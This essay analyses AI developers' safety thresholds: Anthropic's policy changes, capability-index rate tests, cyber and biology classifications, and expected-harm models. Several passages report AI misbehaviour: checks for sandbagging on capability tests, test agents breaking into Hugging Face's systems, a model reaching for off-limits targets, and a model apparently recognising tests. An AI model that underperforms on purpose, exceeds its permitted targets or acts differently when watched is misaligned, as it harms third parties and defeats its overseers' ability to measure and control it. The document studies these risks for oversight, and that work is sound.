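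Once these safeguards were in place, Anthropic could apply them to later models without deciding whether each one needed them, and it released Claude Opus 4.5 under the same standard. The harder decisions were now about the next thresholds, where precautions would be much more burdensome.

### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the lower AI research threshold was still the ability to fully automate entry-level work. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability were saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

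None of the 16 expected Opus 4.6 to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that this needed a qualification because one of them had never directly said the chance was below 50%, assuming modest improvements to the tools and software around the model. METR wrote its updated review assuming that Anthropic would correct its report.

With the line at 50%, a researcher who puts the chance at 40% gives the same answer as one who puts it at 1%, so a unanimous "no" could come from a group that is seriously worried. Asking each person for a probability would have revealed any such worry.

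The sample is also small. If Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and they had answered independently, a result of zero would be compatible with up to about 17% of all such staff expecting a replacement. The 17% is an upper limit on the share of staff who would disagree, not on the probability that the model has the ability. If the staff share a mistaken view of the model, surveying more of them will not correct it. They also work for a company that wants to release the model, which could affect their answers.

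Still, the people surveyed know what the job involves and see the model fail at parts of it that no benchmark includes. If Opus 4.6 could do everything an entry-level researcher does, someone who uses it every day would probably have noticed. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the model can do now than of what it will be able to do in the next three months.

One advantage of a three-month forecast is that Anthropic can soon check it. If it asked its staff the same question about every model, it could record how often they were right. But until a model reaches the threshold, that record will contain only correct predictions that no model would reach it, so it won't show whether the staff would recognise one that was about to.

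In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews such documents in detail, agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but wrote that the system for deciding this "has broken down". He thought the formal tests were no longer very informative, though he considered every other company's system worse.

Anthropic accepted part of this criticism. In its log of policy changes, it said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to analyse the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. As with Opus 4, Anthropic took a precaution without settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

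Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 had held back on its dangerous-capability tests. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from tests of several versions of the model and had another Claude model grade them for refusals and deliberate mistakes. A researcher then reviewed the suspicious ones. This can catch obvious underperformance, but a grader that sees only the transcript may be unable to tell a deliberate mistake from an accidental one.

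### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The announcement of version 3.0 described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's models pass most quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

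The largest change was to what happens after a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic makes no unconditional promise to follow the recommendations. It still says it will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. If its competitors all have strong safeguards, it says it will delay until it matches them.

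Anthropic gives two reasons. The first is that a single company may be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The second is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

In 2023 Anthropic had been stricter. It excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for measuring risk, and wrote that a danger from those models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own. That position can be reconciled with its later argument from competition, since a model may be just as dangerous as before while a pause does less good. But the later argument does not depend on the quality of the tests, so Anthropic would have had the same reason to give up an unconditional pause even with a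 perfect test of biological danger.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It relies on a "strong argument" for safety instead of a list of required controls. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company can change the policy at any time, so the policy depends on trust.

### The higher biology threshold

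The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new type. The test case is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose effects could be as bad as those of COVID-19.

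"Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed baseline matters because a comparison with last year's model would make each new release look like a small increase in danger, even if the increases added up to a large one.

Anthropic has treated its recent models as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, with varying confidence. For Claude Mythos 5, released in mid-2026, Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, also placed that model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the CB-1 threshold.

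These judgements now rest largely on exercises with human experts. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR found that the newest automated test for CB-2, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from the Claude Opus 4.8 card of 28 May. Exercises with people resemble the real threat more closely than a quiz does, but they take longer to organise, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

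#### What the expert teams achieved with Mythos 5.2

For Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, participants worked with the model's help on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in the exercise with Opus 5.5. If the teams had 16 hours (two working days) in both exercises, the model made them about 7.5 times as fast, compared with 4.2 times for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

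The reports were still poor as practical plans, and none has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with little relevance and overestimating how new a small variation was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. Time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next while feasibility stayed low, so the conclusion depends on which measure gets more weight. A published cutoff for feasibility would have let readers see how close the model came to reaching it.

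He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden change in advance, because somebody may find a way round the models' present weaknesses. Suppose a plan has ten steps and works only if the model gets every one right. At 80% accuracy per step, the plan works 11% of the time. At 95%, it works 60% of the time. A moderate improvement in judgement could therefore turn a model that produces mostly useless plans into one that produces mostly workable ones, with no intermediate model to serve as a warning. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden change with scale among the limits of its assessment of misaligned AI.

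The exercise may also have understated what Mythos 5.2 can do. Teams reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the product and its tools rather than the model.

The consequences of a wrong judgement depend on who can use the model. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions as a precaution when it launched Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model with different safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Underestimating the model's ability would therefore matter most if an attacker bypassed Fable's safeguards or gained access to Mythos.

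### Worn-out tests and moved thresholds

Critics can point out that Anthropic repeatedly loosened its rules as its models approached the limits. Anthropic answers that the early tests measured the risk poorly, which is true of many of them. The threshold of passing half of five programming tasks was never based on a measured level of danger, and a biology quiz that nearly every new model passes gives almost no information about a model's risk.

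But a poor test only justifies replacing it with a better test of the same danger, just as new face recognition software justifies changing the score threshold but not accepting a higher false match rate. Anthropic can replace a quiz with an exercise for expert teams and still check whether the model reaches the level of danger that Anthropic described before.

On 26 May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5, Anthropic also revised the description of its novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording is narrower because it covers only models that substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help.

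The difference in wording could affect a decision. The 2025 threshold covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers comes close to that description, but the model did not cross the threshold as worded in 2026. The narrower threshold may still be better. If expertise is the main obstacle to a new weapon, a model that only speeds up literature searches adds less risk than the 2025 wording implies.

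The threshold for AI research also changed. The 2025 version had a separate level for automating entry-level research. The current threshold is crossed only if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic now has a separate threshold for misaligned models with extensive access to sensitive systems, so it has not dropped the concern about sabotage. But finding that a model can do all entry-level research would no longer be enough to cross any threshold.

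Anthropic publishes each change with its date and a reason, which makes this comparison possible. Whenever it revises a threshold, it could also assess the current model under both the old and the new wording. The revision would have made no difference to that release if both assessments gave the same result. If they differed, Anthropic would have to defend the new danger level directly and could not rely on the faults of the old test.

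## Thresholds on the rate of AI progress

The second part of Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. No set of tasks can show whether a model has caused one, so somebody has to measure how quickly successive models improve and decide what pace would be abnormal. This approach became more attractive as models saturated the task-based tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, passed almost all the automated research tasks that the company had once used as rule-out tests, as had the models just before it.

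### One scale for many benchmarks

Measuring a trend over several years requires a scale that outlasts individual tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model *m* has an ability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α:

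score(m, b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how fast scores rise as ability increases, so a benchmark with a steep slope is likely to saturate quickly.

A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Although these definitions depend on each other, enough overlapping results determine everything except the zero point and the size of a unit, which Epoch AI has to choose. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

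An invented example shows how old tests connect to new ones. Every slope is 1, and the old test's difficulty is 0. Model A takes only the old test and scores 50%, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the old test, so its ability is 2. It scores 50% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. Model C takes only the new test and scores 88%, so its ability is 4. A and C are on the same scale, even though they have no test in common, because B took both tests.

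Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare candidates from different years, since a mark of 60% shows more ability on a harder paper. A board can put some of the same questions in both papers. If this year's candidates do as well as last year's on the shared questions but worse on the rest, the rest of this year's paper is probably harder. Adjusting the marks for this is called equating. The ECI uses the same family of statistical methods, item response theory, but it links tests mostly through shared candidates (models that took both tests) instead of shared questions.

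A bad link distorts every comparison that depends on it. If model B had seen some of the new test's answers and scored 73% on it, the new test's difficulty would be estimated as 1 and model C's ability as 3. The ECI itself has many links, so one leak distorts it less. But it joins tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and writing, whereas exam boards write each year's paper to the same syllabus.

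Ho and colleagues found that the estimated abilities of AI models rose roughly in a straight line over time, although their method uses no dates. A threshold on the rate of progress relies on this steady trend, which makes a change of pace easier to recognise.

### A common criterion for three companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) turned three companies' promises about automated AI research into one numerical rule. OpenAI's threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, where automated research is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

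The first two thresholds both correspond to an extra year's progress at the normal rate, if "several months" means three. If r₀ is the normal progress per month, a year at double speed produces (2r₀ − r₀) × 12 = 12r₀ of extra progress, and three months at five times normal speed produce (5r₀ − r₀) × 3 = 12r₀.

Anterola and colleagues adopt the faster version as a minimum for all three companies. A developer crosses the threshold if

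(Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ) ≥ 5r₀

where Cₙ is the score of its newest record-setting model and tₙ is the release date. The earlier model must be at least three months older, so that frequent releases can't prevent the rule from ever applying.

The two thresholds differ even though they represent the same amount of extra progress. A developer that progressed at double speed for ten years would meet Anthropic's rate condition but never OpenAI's. The common rule deliberately uses the more permissive wording because it is meant to be a minimum that every company has already accepted.

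Anterola and colleagues propose measuring ability with the ECI. They considered METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete, but judged it close to saturation by May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the time horizon is easier to interpret, because the ECI isn't tied to any quantity outside the benchmarks.

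### Did Claude Mythos Preview break the trend?

Anterola and colleagues tested their rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart in the model's system card. The chart shows Anthropic's own version of the index, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

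Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) scored 145 on the index, Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) scored 152 and Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) scored 161. The baseline is the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Interval | Days | Points gained | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 357 | 16 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | 7 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
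| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 134 | 16 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 61 | 9 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

Opus 4.6 was too recent to serve as the predecessor, so the rule compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5. This gives a rate of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline, which does not cross the threshold. Measured from Opus 4.6, the rate is about 54 points a year, which is still below the threshold. The shorter interval also makes the rate more sensitive to mistakes, since misreading one score by a point changes it by six points a year over the 61 days from Opus 4.6, but by less than three over the 134 days from Opus 4.5.

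Small errors in reading the scores would not change the verdict. Even if all four scores behind the higher figure were off by one point in the direction that raises the ratio, the ratio would be 4.6. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the baseline.

It needed only about 157 to double the baseline, so it exceeded the pace in Anthropic's definition. However, it did so over four and a half months instead of a year, and Anthropic's threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. The choice of multiplier, two or five, matters more here than the choice of predecessor.

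Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the baseline rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a line to a company's scores over a fixed period, either 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024, but their worked example uses only two models released about a year apart. A longer period would give a more precise baseline, and a lower one if progress had already accelerated. Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold if the baseline had been below 8.7 points a year.

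A developer can also lower its measured rate by delaying a release. If Anthropic had released the same model 60 days later, the rate from Opus 4.5 would have been 30 points a year, less than double the baseline. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date.

### How Anthropic explained the rise

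Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its record-setting models, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. Across the three breakpoints it tried, the later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one.

Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of hard benchmarks. Near the top of a benchmark, a small change in score implies a large change in ability. With a slope of 1, a rise from 95% to 97% adds about 0.53 units of ability, while a rise from 50% to 52% adds 0.08. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars.

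Anthropic meant to use the index to rule out acceleration by AI. It reasoned that if capabilities were not improving faster than before, AI could not be speeding up their improvement. The first model it assessed this way was above the trend, so it had to explain the rise by other means. It concluded that AI had not doubled the rate of progress, and gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers responsible for the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from AI. If they are right, that largely settles the question for this model. Readers cannot check the claim because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it gave external reviewers more information.

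Anthropic also argued that the index can't show how Mythos Preview will affect the rate of progress, because any acceleration before April 2026 came from older models. This is true, but it is more a limitation of the test than a reason for reassurance, since a newer model will probably speed up AI progress at least as much as the older ones did.

The third reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply

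40^x = 2, so x ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

Progress would then be about 30% faster. But the exponent is hard to measure, and if it were 0.5, a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to double the rate of progress.

The survey figure is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers the straightforward reading that the model is as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast. If that were true, the article's author would expect very powerful AI much sooner.

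Anthropic also followed up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and in some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

None of this evidence was decisive, and Anthropic based its verdict mainly on its staff's everyday experience with Mythos Preview. They did not find it close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

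*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the jump, raises the possibility that it began a faster trend. One model is not enough evidence to tell a new trend from a single burst. Anthropic's next card, in May 2026, added little evidence because it reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's index ignores models that set no record. The time without a new record still lowers the average rate of progress. From Opus 4.5 to the date of that card, the record rose by 16 points in 185 days, 1.9 times the baseline rate.

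### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development shows "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that people remain involved, although AI is automating some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

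Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This explanation is plausible. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai discussing Gemini 4 and "our most ambitious pre-training run yet" months before the release. But the quote doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from a larger training run. Google could estimate that by training smaller models with the old and new methods, using the same amount of computing power for each.

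By contrast, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that he also linked it to faster releases. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google was already citing its release pace as a sign of such progress.

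Both accounts could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each model without raising the rate of progress, if every improvement takes more work than the last. AI's contribution may also have grown after October, when Google released more Gemini 4 models. But Google has a commercial reason to emphasise self-improvement to investors and a regulatory reason to play it down in a safety report. Outsiders can't recompute an internal index to check which account fits better.

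### How a rate threshold can fail

If the baseline moves with recent progress, almost any pace can look normal. Suppose a developer's index rises by 16 points in the first year, then by 32, 64 and 128 points in the next three. Progress is never more than twice as fast as in the year before, but by the fourth year it is eight times as fast as in the first and crosses the threshold. The real figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. The rate from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 3.3 times the early baseline but only 1.5 times the rate from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

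Anterola and colleagues therefore insist on a fixed period. Anthropic used 2018 to 2024 as the baseline period up to version 3.0 of its policy, but version 3.2 compares progress with the rate expected "in the absence of significant AI contributions". That wording also prevents AI's own contributions from raising the baseline, but nobody can measure such a rate directly.

Even with a fixed baseline, AI capabilities can grow steadily to a dangerous level without crossing a rate threshold. A score of 175 in April 2026 would have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's scores grew at the baseline rate from Mythos Preview's 161, they would reach 175 about ten months later without crossing it. A rate threshold can warn that safeguards may soon fall behind, but a developer still needs a separate limit on what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues use rates only for automated research, and estimate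 expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The result also depends on whether each ECI point represents the same amount of improvement. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI ability, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If each point above 145 represented twice as much real improvement as a point in the baseline period, Mythos Preview's rate would be 5.3 times the baseline and would cross the threshold. If each represented half as much, the rate would be only 1.3 times the baseline. Choosing different values for the two reference models would not affect the result, because it would rescale the baseline and the recent rise equally.

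Agreement between indices is only limited evidence that their scales are evenly spaced. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler version of the formula to a different set of benchmarks and ranks 74 models in an order similar to Epoch AI's. But it compares only rankings, which stay the same even if a scale is stretched unevenly.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the rate. According to Anterola and colleagues, Ho and colleagues found the slope fairly robust to that choice. Anthropic found its slope ratio relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks, but still named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. A single number also doesn't show which skills improved, and for automated research, a jump in coding and experiment design would matter more than an equal jump in general knowledge. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into four because most people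 do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the reverse.

A developer could meet a threshold on the rate of progress by adding computing power, even if AI did nothing to speed up the work. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. A developer could achieve this with 27 times as much computing power and the usual threefold improvement in algorithms.

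The opposite error is also possible, and it weakens Anthropic's use of the index as a rule-out test. If computing power stopped growing while AI helped researchers make algorithms nine times as efficient, the total gain would still be ninefold. The index would stay on trend even though AI had doubled the rate of algorithmic progress. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the index alone, so a developer should also report how its computing power and research staff have grown.

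Anterola and colleagues argue that a sharp acceleration may deserve a response whatever caused it, since defences against misuse have less time to adapt. That is a good reason to act before the cause is settled. It doesn't solve the problem of timing, because Mythos Preview's own effect on AI research could appear only in the scores of later models, after Anthropic's staff had used it to help build them.

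## Cyber and biological misuse: one capability threshold, changing harm

The harm criminals do with an AI model depends on how many of them use it, whom they attack and how well the victims are defended. A test of the model's abilities measures none of these. OpenAI still defines its cyber thresholds by ability, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model would add.

### Two definitions of a dangerous model

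OpenAI set two levels for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

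OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High capability level, and also during development if a model reaches the Critical level. It also promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This wording dates from September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues still used it in July 2026. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 definitions in September 2026, although it had announced a revision of its framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

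Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model that can automate break-ins adds little harm if only a few vetted defenders can use it. A model may also cross Google DeepMind's threshold without being High. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording may cover that case, since it gives automation only as an example of removing bottlenecks.

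Neither threshold contains a number. Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't estimate how likely a High model is to cause such harm.

### How OpenAI classified its models

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of how well the model can solve professional-level hacking puzzles, consistently exploit flaws in web applications, and carry out complete operations in simulated networks. Past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had required all three skills, so a model that failed any of the tests was probably below High.

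GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a real hardened target. OpenAI therefore had no definite evidence that the model was High, but could not rule it out and applied the safeguards as a precaution. Chief executive Sam Altman was less guarded, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

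OpenAI had placed the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. It scored 87% on the consistency test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The test had 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The models differed more clearly in the simulated networks, where GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12.

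On one set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both the puzzles and the consistency test as saturated.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber classification | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High, because OpenAI could not rule it out | 5 February 2026 |
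| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | By 7 August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 1 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | High, below Critical | 22 September 2026 |

Astra's classification also began as a precaution. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model was Critical, and it released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached this level, but it made the decision using the 2025 definition.

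The evidence for that decision was strong but not conclusive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, without experts guiding its research. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results from the browser and operating system would apply to other targets.

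### From ability to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues connect ability to harm by estimating three quantities for each kind of attack: the number of attempts per year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm from each success (h). Their product is the expected harm. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this product with AI and without it, summed over all kinds of attack and adjusted for who can use the model:

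added harm = s × Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The factor s is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, and less than 1 if only approved customers can. It can exceed 1 if the developer releases open weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

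Suppose criminals attempt a hypothetical attack 100,000 times a year. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $50 million. If attacks also become so cheap that criminals make twice as many attempts, the model adds $200 million, although its test score is unchanged.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate with AI | s | Added harm, million dollars |
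|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises the success rate | 100,000 | 3% | 1 | 50 |
| Attempts also double | 200,000 | 3% | 1 | 200 |
| Attempts double, defences improve | 200,000 | 1.5% | 1 | 100 |
| Attempts double, approved customers only | 200,000 | 3% | 0.05 | 10 |
| Attempts double, open weights | 200,000 | 3% | 3 | 600 |

In the third case, better defences halve the success rate with and without AI, so the baseline falls to 50 million dollars. AI's contribution should be measured against this baseline, which assumes the same defences but no AI. This year's total is 150 million, so AI added 100 million. Comparing that total with last year's 100 million would put the increase from AI at only 50 million.

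Complex attacks have several stages, and P is the product of the success rates at each one. Suppose an attack has three stages with success rates of 90%, 50% and 5%, so 2.25% of attempts succeed. A model that makes the first stage certain to succeed raises the overall rate only to 2.5%, while one that raises the last stage's rate to 10% doubles the overall rate to 4.5%. A perfect score on a test of one skill can therefore mean little extra harm if another stage is the bottleneck.

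Anterola and colleagues also apply their model using illustrative parameters. They start from global cybercrime damage of about 500 billion dollars a year and calculate that access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to fall to about 1.5% of public exposure to keep the added harm below one billion dollars. This implies that public release would add about 67 billion dollars in harm. The estimate of global damage has a 90% interval from 100 billion to one trillion dollars, and the added harm scales with it. At the low end, access would have to fall only to about 7.5% of public exposure.

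They take the one-billion-dollar limit from California's Senate Bill 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Their estimate is a yearly total, so thousands of small frauds could exceed the limit without any single incident being catastrophic under the law. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

### Attackers, defences and the comparison group

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had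 seen.

In the equation, N grew while the attackers' techniques stayed the same. A threshold for the newest and most capable models could miss this growth, because an older open model may be good enough for routine attacks. Resold access also makes s larger than the developer intended. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all the attacks, P depends mainly on whether organisations take those precautions.

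Defences also affect thresholds that describe only ability. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice, and that experts disagree on what counts as state-of-the-art security. If software companies fix the kinds of flaws that Astra can find, the model may no longer be able to break into a "hardened" system. It would then fall below Critical even though neither the model nor the definition had changed.

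A model's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. For its High biology threshold, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds have no explicit comparison. Amazon's cyber threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, is based on what a model adds to other publicly available research and tools. Suppose novices succeed at a task 2% of the time with 2021 tools, 4% with the best free model and 5% with a new one. The new model adds three percentage points compared with 2021 tools and one compared with the best free model.

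Both figures are useful. Comparison with 2021 shows the total increase in danger, while comparison with current tools shows the effect of withholding this model. But under the second approach, a model with an unchanged score can drop below the threshold because free models have improved.

AI can also cause harm without an attacker. In 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model responsible was still unreleased. When OpenAI later simulated similar conditions without its cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test. In a separate simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of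 being in a test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A laboratory trial with novices

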